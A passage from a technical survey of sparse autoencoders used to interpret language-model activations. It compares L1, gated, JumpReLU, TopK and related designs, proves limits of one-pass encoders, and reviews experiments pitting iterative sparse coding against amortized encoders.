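This is below 1 for any positive λ, and it is 0.9 in the three-atom example with λ = 0.1. The same formula describes the bias in a trained L1 autoencoder without an offset, even though its codes differ from those of sparse coding. The formula holds because scaling one feature's encoder weights and bias scales all its coefficients, and at a minimum no such scaling can reduce the loss.

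### Feature suppression in a language model

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured the effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 atoms on the 512-dimensional residual stream after each of the model's six layers. Their loss averages the squared error over the d dimensions and adds c times the L1 norm. For an isolated feature of strength g, the loss is minimized by a coefficient of g − cd/2, or zero if g is less than cd/2. With their c of 0.002, this formula predicts that each active feature's coefficient shrinks by 0.512, which equals λ in the objective with the factor of one half.

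The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the inputs in layers 1 to 5, and 99.5 per cent as long in layer 6. This ratio overstates shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even without any bias. A ratio of 0.87 could arise without shrinkage if the autoencoder left about 24 per cent of the squared length unexplained.

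Fine-tuning gives better evidence. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, so that the same features stayed active on each input, and trained the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature without the L1 penalty. In layers 1 to 5, the ratios rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. Squared error fell by 9 per cent. Running the language model on reconstructions raises its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and fine-tuning removed 24 per cent of that increase. Training only the scaling factors reduced squared error by 6 per cent and removed 16 per cent of the perplexity increase. When Wright and Sharkey also trained parts of the encoder without the penalty, the codes became far less sparse.

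The one-feature model predicts that fine-tuning adds the same amount to every coefficient. As predicted, the amount added in layer 5 was almost uncorrelated with the logarithm of a feature's strength (−0.08). But it was larger for features that were active more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Wright and Sharkey suspect that interference makes the encoder's estimates of rare features noisy, which fine-tuning the decoder can't repair. Overlap between atoms could also contribute, since it changes how much each coefficient loses.

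### Gated SAEs

A ReLU encoder uses the same number to determine whether a feature is active and to estimate its strength. Interference often makes the encoder's value for an absent feature slightly positive. Lowering the bias removes these false positives, but it also lowers the coefficient whenever the feature is present.

The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates the two tasks:

z = 1[W_gate·x + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag·x + b_mag)

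The first factor is 1 if the feature passes the gate and 0 otherwise, and the second gives its strength. To save parameters, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive number. Let g = ReLU(W_gate·x + b_gate). The loss is

‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖g‖₁ + ‖x − D̄g‖₂²

where D̄ is a copy of the dictionary that the last term cannot change. That term is needed because the gate's step function passes no gradient.

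The last two terms are the L1 autoencoder objective for g with the dictionary held fixed. L1 sparse coding therefore still guides which atoms are active, but the dictionary learns from unpenalized coefficients. Statisticians similarly correct the lasso by using it to select variables and then refitting the regression on those variables alone. A gated SAE does not fully separate selection from estimation, because the shared weights also receive gradients from the first term.

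Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 on a one-layer model, whereas the γ of ordinary L1 autoencoders fell further below 1 as λ increased. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated SAEs needed half as many active features to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. The ordinary autoencoders were given 50 per cent more atoms in this comparison because gated SAEs take more compute to train. In a blinded study of 342 features, raters found the gated features at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones, with an estimated advantage of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 (90 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.26).

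Removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but the autoencoder still performed much worse than the gated SAE. They concluded that gated training also learns better directions. Letting the auxiliary term adjust the dictionary made performance worse, which supports this conclusion.

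The optimality conditions suggest how shrinkage could damage the dictionary. Suppose that the true features are orthogonal, their coefficients are never negative, and the atoms match the features. Each active atom k then leaves λdₖ in the residual, so the dictionary update Σzⱼr pulls atom j towards every atom that is active at the same time. A learned offset can cancel this pull for features that occur together only by chance, but not for correlated features. When features are correlated, the true dictionary is therefore not a minimum of the L1 objective, for either sparse coding or an autoencoder. Rescaling the coefficients after training does not correct the atoms' directions.

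### Penalising or fixing L0

Two other designs replace L1 with a direct control on the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use the JumpReLU activation, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θⱼ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature learns its own threshold. A gated SAE with shared weights computes the same kind of function, but JumpReLU SAEs have a simpler loss:

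‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₀

A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a given input unchanged, so the threshold's gradient is zero on almost every input. But the average loss over all inputs does change smoothly. Raising θⱼ slightly removes the activations just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one and increases the reconstruction error. Training estimates this trade-off from the inputs whose values lie within a narrow window around the threshold. The penalty updates only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and the dictionary learn from reconstruction error alone.

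On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 atoms preserved the model's predictions better than gated SAEs with the same average L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Human raters judged the features of all three types similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of each dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

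Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fix L0 at k instead of penalising it. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values of W(x − b) and sets the rest to zero, as Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The main loss is just ‖x − x̂‖₂², where x̂ is the reconstruction, and an extra term helps to revive dead atoms. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4's activations, and only 7 per cent of the atoms were dead. But running GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute.

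Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping each input's active atoms and recomputing their coefficients to minimise the squared error. The coefficients rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders. As in the gated experiment, correcting the coefficients closed only part of the gap between the two.

TopK gives a full stop and a rare technical term the same number of features. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this constraint by keeping the largest kB values across a batch of B inputs, so k is only the average number of features per input. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so an input's code does not depend on the other inputs.

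### Negative coefficients

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes are normally non-negative, whereas coefficients in the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field could have either sign. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, allow both signs again by keeping the k values largest in absolute size, along with their signs. In one example, a feature had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". In tests on four language models, they report better reconstruction and interpretability than with TopK or JumpReLU.

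The reconstruction result may depend on the training procedure. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite for Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, where AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let features in the gated design take negative as well as positive values. With half as many atoms, their autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as ordinary gated ones, or more. But in a blinded check, raters could seldom say how a feature's positive and negative sides were opposed.

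### What remains of the equivalence

Each design corresponds to a different sparse coding problem. The table shows what each activation function does to the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.7), leaving aside auxiliary terms for dead features:

| Design | Output | Loss | Sparse coding problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.3 | (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0) | Squared error + L1 | L1 penalty, non-negative code |
| Gated, cut-off 0.3 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | Squared error + L1 and auxiliary error on the gate | L1 selection, then coefficients without a penalty |
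| JumpReLU, θ = 0.3 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | Squared error + L0 | L0 penalty, non-negative code |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | Squared error | At most k non-zeros, non-negative code |
| BatchTopK | Depends on the batch | Squared error | At most k non-zeros on average, non-negative code |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7) | Squared error | At most k non-zeros, either sign |

Zhu and colleagues derive the encoders in the L1, JumpReLU and TopK rows by taking one step from a code of zero and adjusting the result to suit the penalty. For an L1 penalty, the adjustment is the soft thresholding in ISTA. For an L0 penalty, keeping a value β adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds ½β² to the error, so the best choice is to keep β unchanged if it exceeds √(2λ) and otherwise set it to zero, which is what a JumpReLU does. With a limit of k non-zeros, the best choice is to keep the k largest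 values, as TopK does.

The derivation by Zhu and colleagues uses a step size of 1. With an overcomplete dictionary, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is at least m/n, so this step is too large to guarantee progress, and the trained encoder weights have to compensate. They also suggest that JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU because a plain ReLU corresponds to a penalty of almost zero. This explanation is doubtful because a ReLU encoder's learned bias can subtract λ, as soft thresholding does.

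As with L1, the autoencoder's minimum cannot be lower than that of the corresponding L0 problem. Once the set of active atoms is fixed, the L0 problem does not penalise the size of their coefficients, so in the best code dⱼ·r is 0 for every active atom, rather than λ as under L1. Exact L0 codes therefore have no shrinkage. TopK autoencoders meet the condition dⱼ·r = 0 only approximately, since recomputing the coefficients still reduced their error in the test by Gao and colleagues.

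The L0 problem is not convex, so a code can be better than all nearby codes without being the best. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) again give an example, with x = (0.6, 0.8) and an L0 penalty of λ = 0.1. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) reconstructs x exactly, so its objective is just the penalty of 0.2. Dropping atom 1 would add 0.18 to the error and dropping atom 2 would add 0.32, but either would reduce the penalty by only 0.1. Adding atom 3 would increase the penalty by 0.1 without reducing the error. No change to a single coefficient lowers the objective, yet the code (0, 0, 1) has an objective of only 0.1. With the L1 penalty, ISTA converges from any starting point to the solution that uses only atom 3.

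L0 can recover the true code from noiseless data under a weaker restricted isometry condition than L1 needs, but no known efficient method always finds the L0 solution. Replacing L1 with L0 removes both a bias from the solution and the assurance that a solver can find and verify it.

### SAEs in 2026

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five open collections of SAEs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Three use JumpReLU, two use TopK, and none uses a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK. Barez and colleagues describe the L1 autoencoder as mainly a baseline, but still give its loss as the standard definition of an SAE. He, Wang and colleagues also introduce SAEs with the L1 loss before training their own with L0. A reader who assumes that the definition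 in such a paper applies to the paper's own SAEs would be wrong about their training objective.

Gated SAEs still use an L1 penalty. Wieciech and colleagues also use an L1-type penalty, which grows in proportion to how far the gate's value is beyond its threshold.

The clearest direct comparisons of L1 and L0 training still date from 2024, and they mostly measure reconstruction at a given sparsity. Barez and colleagues warn that improving this measure does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks, and that few comparisons account for differences between random seeds, which can be larger than the differences between designs. Comparisons also understate the quality of the L1 baseline's dictionary if the baseline keeps many tiny coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than reaching the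 same sparsity with a stronger penalty.

### Choosing the wrong sparsity

With TopK, the researcher has to choose k, the number of active features. Barez and colleagues cite values from 32 to 150 as common. JumpReLU training can also aim for a chosen L0, as He and colleagues did with targets of 80 and 160. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features, so the choice affects more than reconstruction quality.

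An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two features at right angles each have strength 1, and the inputs are equally often the first feature alone, the second alone, or both together. A TopK autoencoder with two atoms and k = 1 can use only one atom per input. If the atoms match the features, the total squared error over one input of each kind is 1, because the mixed input loses a feature. Turning the first atom 32° towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.38, the minimum. When k is too low, an atom that mixes features that occur together can therefore give a lower error than one that matches a single feature.

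With k = 2, the correct atoms reconstruct every input perfectly, but so do many others. For example, if the features point at 0° and 90°, atoms at −10° and 100° also give zero error with non-negative coefficients. These atoms need two coefficients for every input, even those with a single feature, and TopK does not penalise this. An L0 penalty would favour the correct atoms. An L1 penalty that is too weak can cause a similar problem, as it did in the 2022 tests by Sharkey and colleagues.

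In real models the true number of active features is unknown, and the best k depends on the measure used. Gao and colleagues tested how well single features of GPT-2 small autoencoders could predict the labels in 61 classification tasks, and found that performance rose with k and then fell. Simple descriptions based on text patterns fitted the features less well as k increased. Removing a feature had more concentrated effects on the model's output as k increased, but this trend reversed at k = 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

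The codes also adapt to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second loss term with four times the original k prevented the decline but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

Reconstruction error alone is not enough to make the choice. With enough atoms, even k = 1 gives perfect reconstruction, because every input can have its own atom, but such a dictionary reveals nothing about the structure of the data. He et al. found that doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 for Qwen3-1.7B had little effect on the variance explained, but generally brought the language model's predictions closer to the original.

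## Exact inference against one-pass encoders, 2024–2026

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders change the sparsity penalty but keep the one-pass encoder. From 2024, several teams instead computed codes with iterative solvers to test how much accuracy the single pass loses and whether more accurate codes come with better features.

### Replacing the encoder after training

Any sparse coding algorithm can use the dictionary of a trained SAE. In a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Lewis Smith discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and computed a new code for each input with the dictionary held fixed, a method known as inference-time optimisation. This makes dictionaries easier to compare, because the same algorithm produces the codes for all of them.

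Smith used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. Starting from a code of zero, it repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the residual and add it to the active set.
2. Move the coefficients of all active atoms in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, by the best distance in that direction.
3. Set any negative coefficient to zero.

The number of rounds sets the target L0. Matching pursuit fixes each coefficient when it picks the atom, whereas gradient pursuit keeps adjusting the earlier ones. Gradient pursuit has no L1 penalty, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients, but its codes are not guaranteed to be optimal because it is greedy.

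On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit preserved the model's predictions clearly better than the original encoders at the same L0. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a good solver can't make up for a bad dictionary. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an average of 99 active features, and it beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit could use only about 20 atoms per input. Keeping only the top k values of the original encoder led to a similar conclusion. This agrees with the later finding of Gao and colleagues that a weak penalty followed by a cut-off can work better than a strong penalty.

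A commenter on the update suspected that the solver was mostly making uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. But the team had also tried keeping the encoder's choice of features and recomputing only their strengths. Gradient pursuit outperformed this method too, so some of the gain came from choosing different features.

It is less clear whether those choices were more meaningful. For one interpretable feature, Smith found that the two methods' activations agreed closely on inputs where the feature was strong but were almost uncorrelated where it was weak. Smith also inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not recommend gradient pursuit as a drop-in replacement without a more detailed study.

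### Why one pass cannot always be exact

O'Neill and colleagues (ICML 2025) proved that training cannot entirely remove the problem, although poor training could still explain the DeepMind result. Their theorem covers data in which each input combines at most k of m features, with k ≥ 2, in a space of n < m dimensions. It shows that no encoder consisting of a linear map and a ReLU can recover every code, even though a suitable solver could, because the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property.

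For the proof, suppose that the codes are non-negative, which suits a ReLU best, and that ReLU(Wx + b) returns the true code z for every input x = Dz. The entry Pᵢⱼ of the matrix P = WD is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the encoder's value for feature i before the ReLU.

1. When only feature j is present, with strength 1, the output for any other feature i must be zero. So Pᵢⱼ + bᵢ ≤ 0.
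2. When only feature i is present, with strength 1, its output must be 1. So Pᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 1.
3. When both are present, the output for feature i must still be 1. So Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ + bᵢ = 1, and subtracting the equation in step 2 gives Pᵢⱼ = 0.
4. Step 1 now gives bᵢ ≤ 0, so Pᵢᵢ = 1 − bᵢ is at least 1. P therefore has non-zero entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which means that its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is m.
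5. But P is the product of W and D, and D maps every code into n dimensions. The rank of P is therefore at most n, which is less than m. This is a contradiction.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the result for encoders without a bias and note that it extends to encoders with one. Step 3 is the core of the argument. Adding feature j must not change the encoder's value for feature i, so the m values must vary independently, but m values computed from only n numbers cannot do that.

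An example from Shi and colleagues, with three directions 120° apart in a plane, shows where an encoder fails. If W contains the three directions, P has ones on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, and its rank is 2. The encoder recovers any single feature exactly. But if features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, each lowers the other's value by ½, and the encoder returns (½, ½, 0). The correct code, (1, 1, 0), is the non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces this input.

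Changing the activation function to JumpReLU or TopK does not avoid the contradiction. Both pass the selected values through unchanged, so steps 2 and 3 still apply. If features can also have strength 2, then 2Pᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 2, which together with step 2 gives Pᵢᵢ = 1, and P again has rank m. A TopK encoder might select the right features on every input, but it cannot also get all their strengths right.

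The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so it is compatible with the positive results for simple autoencoders that Rangamani and colleagues obtained in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those results assume random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary, and that they guarantee the right active features only with high probability. An encoder can satisfy them and still fail on some codes. The theorem also doesn't quantify the error, so a trained encoder's mistakes could be rare or small. Step 3 requires features i and j to occur together, so features that never do, such as two scripts that never share a token, don't constrain the encoder in this way. Finally, the theorem covers only single-pass encoders, not networks with several layers such as LISTA.

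*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for noisy data. Each feature is either on or off, and the task is to compute the probability that a feature is on, given x. No function of a single projection w·x + b gives this probability for every x if the feature's atom overlaps with another, non-parallel atom. A single projection cannot capture explaining away. If features 1 and 2 overlap, the probability that feature 1 is on depends on d₂·x as well as on d₁·x. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and BatchTopK encoders once a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. It does not cover TopK encoders, because whether a feature is active in them depends on the values of all the others.

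### An encoder for three atoms

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) show how these errors arise under the L1 objective. Atom 3 is a positive mix of the other two. With λ = 0.1, the exact code for s times atom 3 is (0, 0, s − 0.1) when s > 0.1. The exact code for a multiple of atom 1 or atom 2 uses only that atom.

Suppose the encoder computes the coefficient of atom 3 as ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). To be exact for inputs of every size that contain only atom 3, it needs b = −0.1 and 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. At least one of the weights must then be 1/1.4 (about 0.71) or more. If it is w₁, any input larger than 0.14 that contains only atom 1 will activate atom 3. If it is w₂, the same is true of atom 2.

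A more negative bias can prevent these false activations at one chosen size. With weights of 2.25 and 2.25 and a bias of −2.25, the encoder is exact for all three atoms at size 1, but not at other sizes. The table compares this encoder with one that has weights of 0.71 and 0.71 and a bias of −0.1:

| Input | Exact coefficient of atom 3 | Encoder exact for atom 3 at every size | Encoder exact for all atoms at size 1 |
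|---|---|---|---|
| Half of atom 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Atom 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twice atom 3 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 4.05 |
| Atom 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Twice atom 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| Atom 1 + atom 2 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 2.25 |

When the input is twice atom 3, the second encoder's coefficient of 4.05 gives an objective of 2.51, even if the other two coefficients are correctly zero. The exact code gives 0.195, and a code of all zeros gives 2. Training would produce a compromise that depends on how often each size and combination occurs in the data.

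When λ is close to zero and the input (x₁, x₂) has no negative entries, the exact coefficient of atom 3 is the smaller of x₁/0.6 and x₂/0.8, which is as much of the atom as fits into the input. A ReLU applied to one weighted sum can't compute this minimum, but a network with one hidden layer can, because the smaller of p and q equals p − ReLU(p − q). An encoder with a hidden layer is therefore a natural step between a one-pass encoder and a full solver.

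### Stronger encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues tested such an encoder, along with iterative sparse coding, on synthetic data. Each 8-dimensional input combined 3 of 16 features. The researchers matched learned features to true ones and averaged the absolute correlation between the matched features' coefficients to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

To isolate the encoder, they first trained it directly on the true codes. The two-layer encoder, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. In a second test, they supplied the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the data. The two-layer encoder scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the one-pass encoder, and optimising each code individually, starting from the SAE's output,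 scored highest.

When the methods had to learn both dictionary and codes, the SAE and the two-layer encoder produced about equally good codes, and sparse coding's codes scored over 10 per cent higher. Sparse coding and the two-layer encoder both learned dictionaries about 10 per cent better than the SAE's. Sparse coding outperformed the SAE for nearly all the numbers of features and dimensions tested. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, and smaller when some features were much more common than others.

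Part of the lead may come from the signs of the feature strengths rather than the number of passes. The strengths came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers, but the paper's sparse coding objective allows either sign. The comparison between the two encoders avoids this problem if both end in the same activation function.

They then trained three models on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and 16,896 atoms. The iterative method was a locally competitive algorithm, in which active features suppress others with overlapping atoms, and it ran for 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o described 500 random features from each model, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. An F1 score measured the quality of these predictions.

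| | One-pass SAE | Two-layer encoder | Iterative coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, normalised | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 |
| Dead atoms | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 of the descriptions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder gave better reconstructions with fewer active features, and its features were much easier to describe. Iterative coding had the largest error, but it used about half as many features as the SAE, so comparing their errors is not fair. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised the iterative method for data on this scale, and that its low interpretability score is probably due to poor training.

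Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger inference might be "too strong" and find features that the model itself can't access. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation, so limiting the analysis to a single linear map and non-linearity is overly restrictive. Their GPT-2 result is good evidence that a stronger encoder need not produce less interpretable features. It does not settle whether the model can access those features, because the F1 score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model uses the feature.

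### Are the codes or the dictionaries at fault?

An SAE can fail because its encoder produces poor codes or because its dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes with synthetic data. Each input usually had 10 active features, with strengths between 0 and 1. To test new combinations as well, they changed which features appeared with the first one. Whenever it was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data.

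They combined different dictionaries with different ways of computing the codes. "FISTA dictionary learning" in the table is classical sparse coding, which alternates between FISTA for the codes and updates of the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Codes | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95, or at least 0.83 (see below) |
| FISTA dictionary learning | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
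| From an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give two figures for recovery with the true dictionary. In their scaling experiment, the MCC is at least 0.95 for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, but in their conclusion they give it as at least 0.83. They don't explain the difference, though the lower figure may refer to the new combinations mentioned in the conclusion. With either figure, the true dictionary does far better than any SAE dictionary in the table, so the data contain enough information to recover the codes.

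Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA made little difference, and the paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Its appendix, however, reports that FISTA consistently improved on the SAE's own codes, especially for new combinations. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with 5,000 features, choosing the best λ for FISTA could raise the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4, a real gain but still far below what the true dictionary allows.

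TopK was an exception when there were only 100 features. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 using the TopK dictionary. Only about half of the features the TopK encoder activated were correct. In a separate experiment, also with 100 features, TopK codes levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, this SAE's main weakness was its encoder rather than its dictionary.

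The other SAEs may have learned poor dictionaries partly because their sparsity penalty was weak. Its weight was 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA, and the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of all features when only 10 per cent were present. Sharkey and colleagues had already found that an SAE with too weak a penalty can reconstruct the data with the wrong atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied FISTA's λ to check whether the difference in weights mattered, but this cannot repair a dictionary that an SAE has already learned under a weak penalty.

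More training data helped classical sparse coding much more than it helped SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, classical sparse coding's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to 0.98 with 1,000. SAEs barely improved or got worse, even with 100,000. But classical sparse coding also failed when there were many features, with an MCC of only about 0.3 at 10,000 features. That experiment used 5,000 training vectors with 10 active features each, so a typical feature appeared in only about five of them. The failure may therefore be due more to the shortage of data than to the number of features. Researchers who study language models can collect billions of activation vectors, so they may not have the same problem.

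Barin-Pacela and colleagues placed three features in two dimensions and trained an SAE with an extra layer of 256 units in its encoder. The training inputs combined features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly on these combinations. On inputs that combined features 1 and 3, its codes were completely wrong, because it encoded them as the combinations from training. A solver avoids this error because it computes each code from the input and the dictionary alone. The two-layer encoder's good results on GPT-2 might therefore not extend to unusual combinations of features, which O'Neill and colleagues did not test.

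On real activations, nobody knows the true features, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, the average accuracies were:

- 95.79 per cent with codes from FISTA dictionary learning
- 94.63 per cent with codes from a TopK SAE
- 95.62 per cent with the raw activations

FISTA dictionary learning beat TopK on all eight datasets and beat the raw activations on six. Exact inference with a learned dictionary is therefore practical at this size, but the 200 iterations used here take about as much computation as 400 encoder passes, because each iteration needs two large matrix multiplications per input and an encoder needs only one.

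The advantage over raw activations is small, at 0.17 percentage points. It was the same on Pythia-70M (92.38 against 92.21), where the SAE matched the raw activations. The classifiers could use the whole code, so the test measures how much useful information the code keeps, not whether any single feature has a clear meaning. The test also does not include new combinations of concepts, for which no public benchmark of natural text exists.

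### Learning dictionaries without one-pass encoders

If wrong dictionaries are a large part of the problem, replacing the encoder after training is too late to fix them. The codes determine how the dictionary changes during training, so better codes might lead to better atoms.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. *DB-KSVD* (2025) adapts K-SVD, the classical method with a fixed limit on L0, to transformer activations. Standard K-SVD updates atoms one at a time because each update uses the previous result. In DB-KSVD, many processors update different atoms in parallel, using the dictionary and codes from the previous round. This reduces the time for millions of vectors with thousands of dimensions from weeks to minutes.

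*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary without gradient training. Its atoms are activation vectors taken from the language model. The algorithm goes through a set of prompts, codes each activation with matching pursuit, and adds the activations that the current dictionary approximates worst.

Another option is to put the solver inside the autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit. At each step, the chosen atom's coefficient is its dot product with the residual. Training updates the dictionary by backpropagating through all the steps. Atoms chosen early tend to capture broad features and later ones add detail, which suits hierarchical features.

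The drawback is that matching pursuit never corrects an earlier choice. Suppose x = (1.3, 0.4), which is atom 1 plus half of atom 3 in the three-atom dictionary. Matching pursuit picks atom 1 first, with a coefficient of 1.3 instead of 1, because atom 3 points partly in the same direction. The residual is (0, 0.4), which matches atom 2 better than atom 3, so the final code is (1.3, 0.4, 0). This code reproduces x exactly but uses the wrong pair of atoms. The L1 solution with λ = 0.1 is (0.94, 0, 0.44), which shrinks the coefficients slightly but uses the right pair.

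Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained this matching pursuit design, with about 32,000 atoms, on Gemma-2-2B activations from 300 million tokens. According to Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, it reconstructed the activations better than the one-pass SAEs it was compared with, but single concepts were harder to detect from its features and training took much longer. Chanin advised against using it as a first choice for practical interpretability work.

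One compromise is to refine an encoder's output with a few solver steps, which takes less compute than exact inference. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) did this for images, using a multilayer version of the L1 objective. Its models did better than models that relied on a LISTA-style encoder alone and were much faster than models that used long runs of ISTA.

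The results for language models are less consistent. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each. Vafaii and colleagues summarise their experiments with ISTA on SAE dictionaries:

- Refining the codes of BatchTopK SAEs improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the features detected concepts.
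- Replacing the encoder with ISTA increased feature splitting in a TopK SAE for Gemma and the number of dead features in a standard SAE for Pythia.
- On Pythia-160M, both refinement and replacement made the features more selective for their target concepts, and generally gave better results when the features were used to change the model's output.

Sun and colleagues' method uses several encoders for different groups. It eliminated dead features on Gemma but detected concepts less well than a standard SAE. Better codes therefore reliably improve reconstruction, but they don't reliably improve the other measures.

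Vafaii and colleagues report the strongest results so far for a method without an encoder. Their model, BeFOND, treats each feature as on or off and estimates the probability that it is on. In each round of inference, a feature gains support from matching the input and loses support from overlapping with other probable features. The objective is probabilistic and has no L1 penalty, so although BeFOND descends from sparse coding, it does not solve the L1 problem.

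BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is trained. Under ordinary gradient descent, an atom moves only on inputs where its feature is active, so the atom for a feature present in one input out of 10,000 moves about a thousand times more slowly than the atom for a feature present in one out of 10. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate. On synthetic data, it recovered the true directions better than the SAEs it was compared with. Removing the competition between overlapping features made recovery worse, especially when they overlapped more.

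On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they measured how accurately a single feature could detect a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. A second benchmark, RAVEL, measured whether changing features could alter one attribute of an entity in the model's output while leaving its other attributes alone. The table gives the scores with 524,288 atoms. Of the one-pass SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, it lists only the best one for each measure:

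| Method | Training tokens | Detection with one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.774 | – |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | – | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, a public JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with a standard optimiser | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

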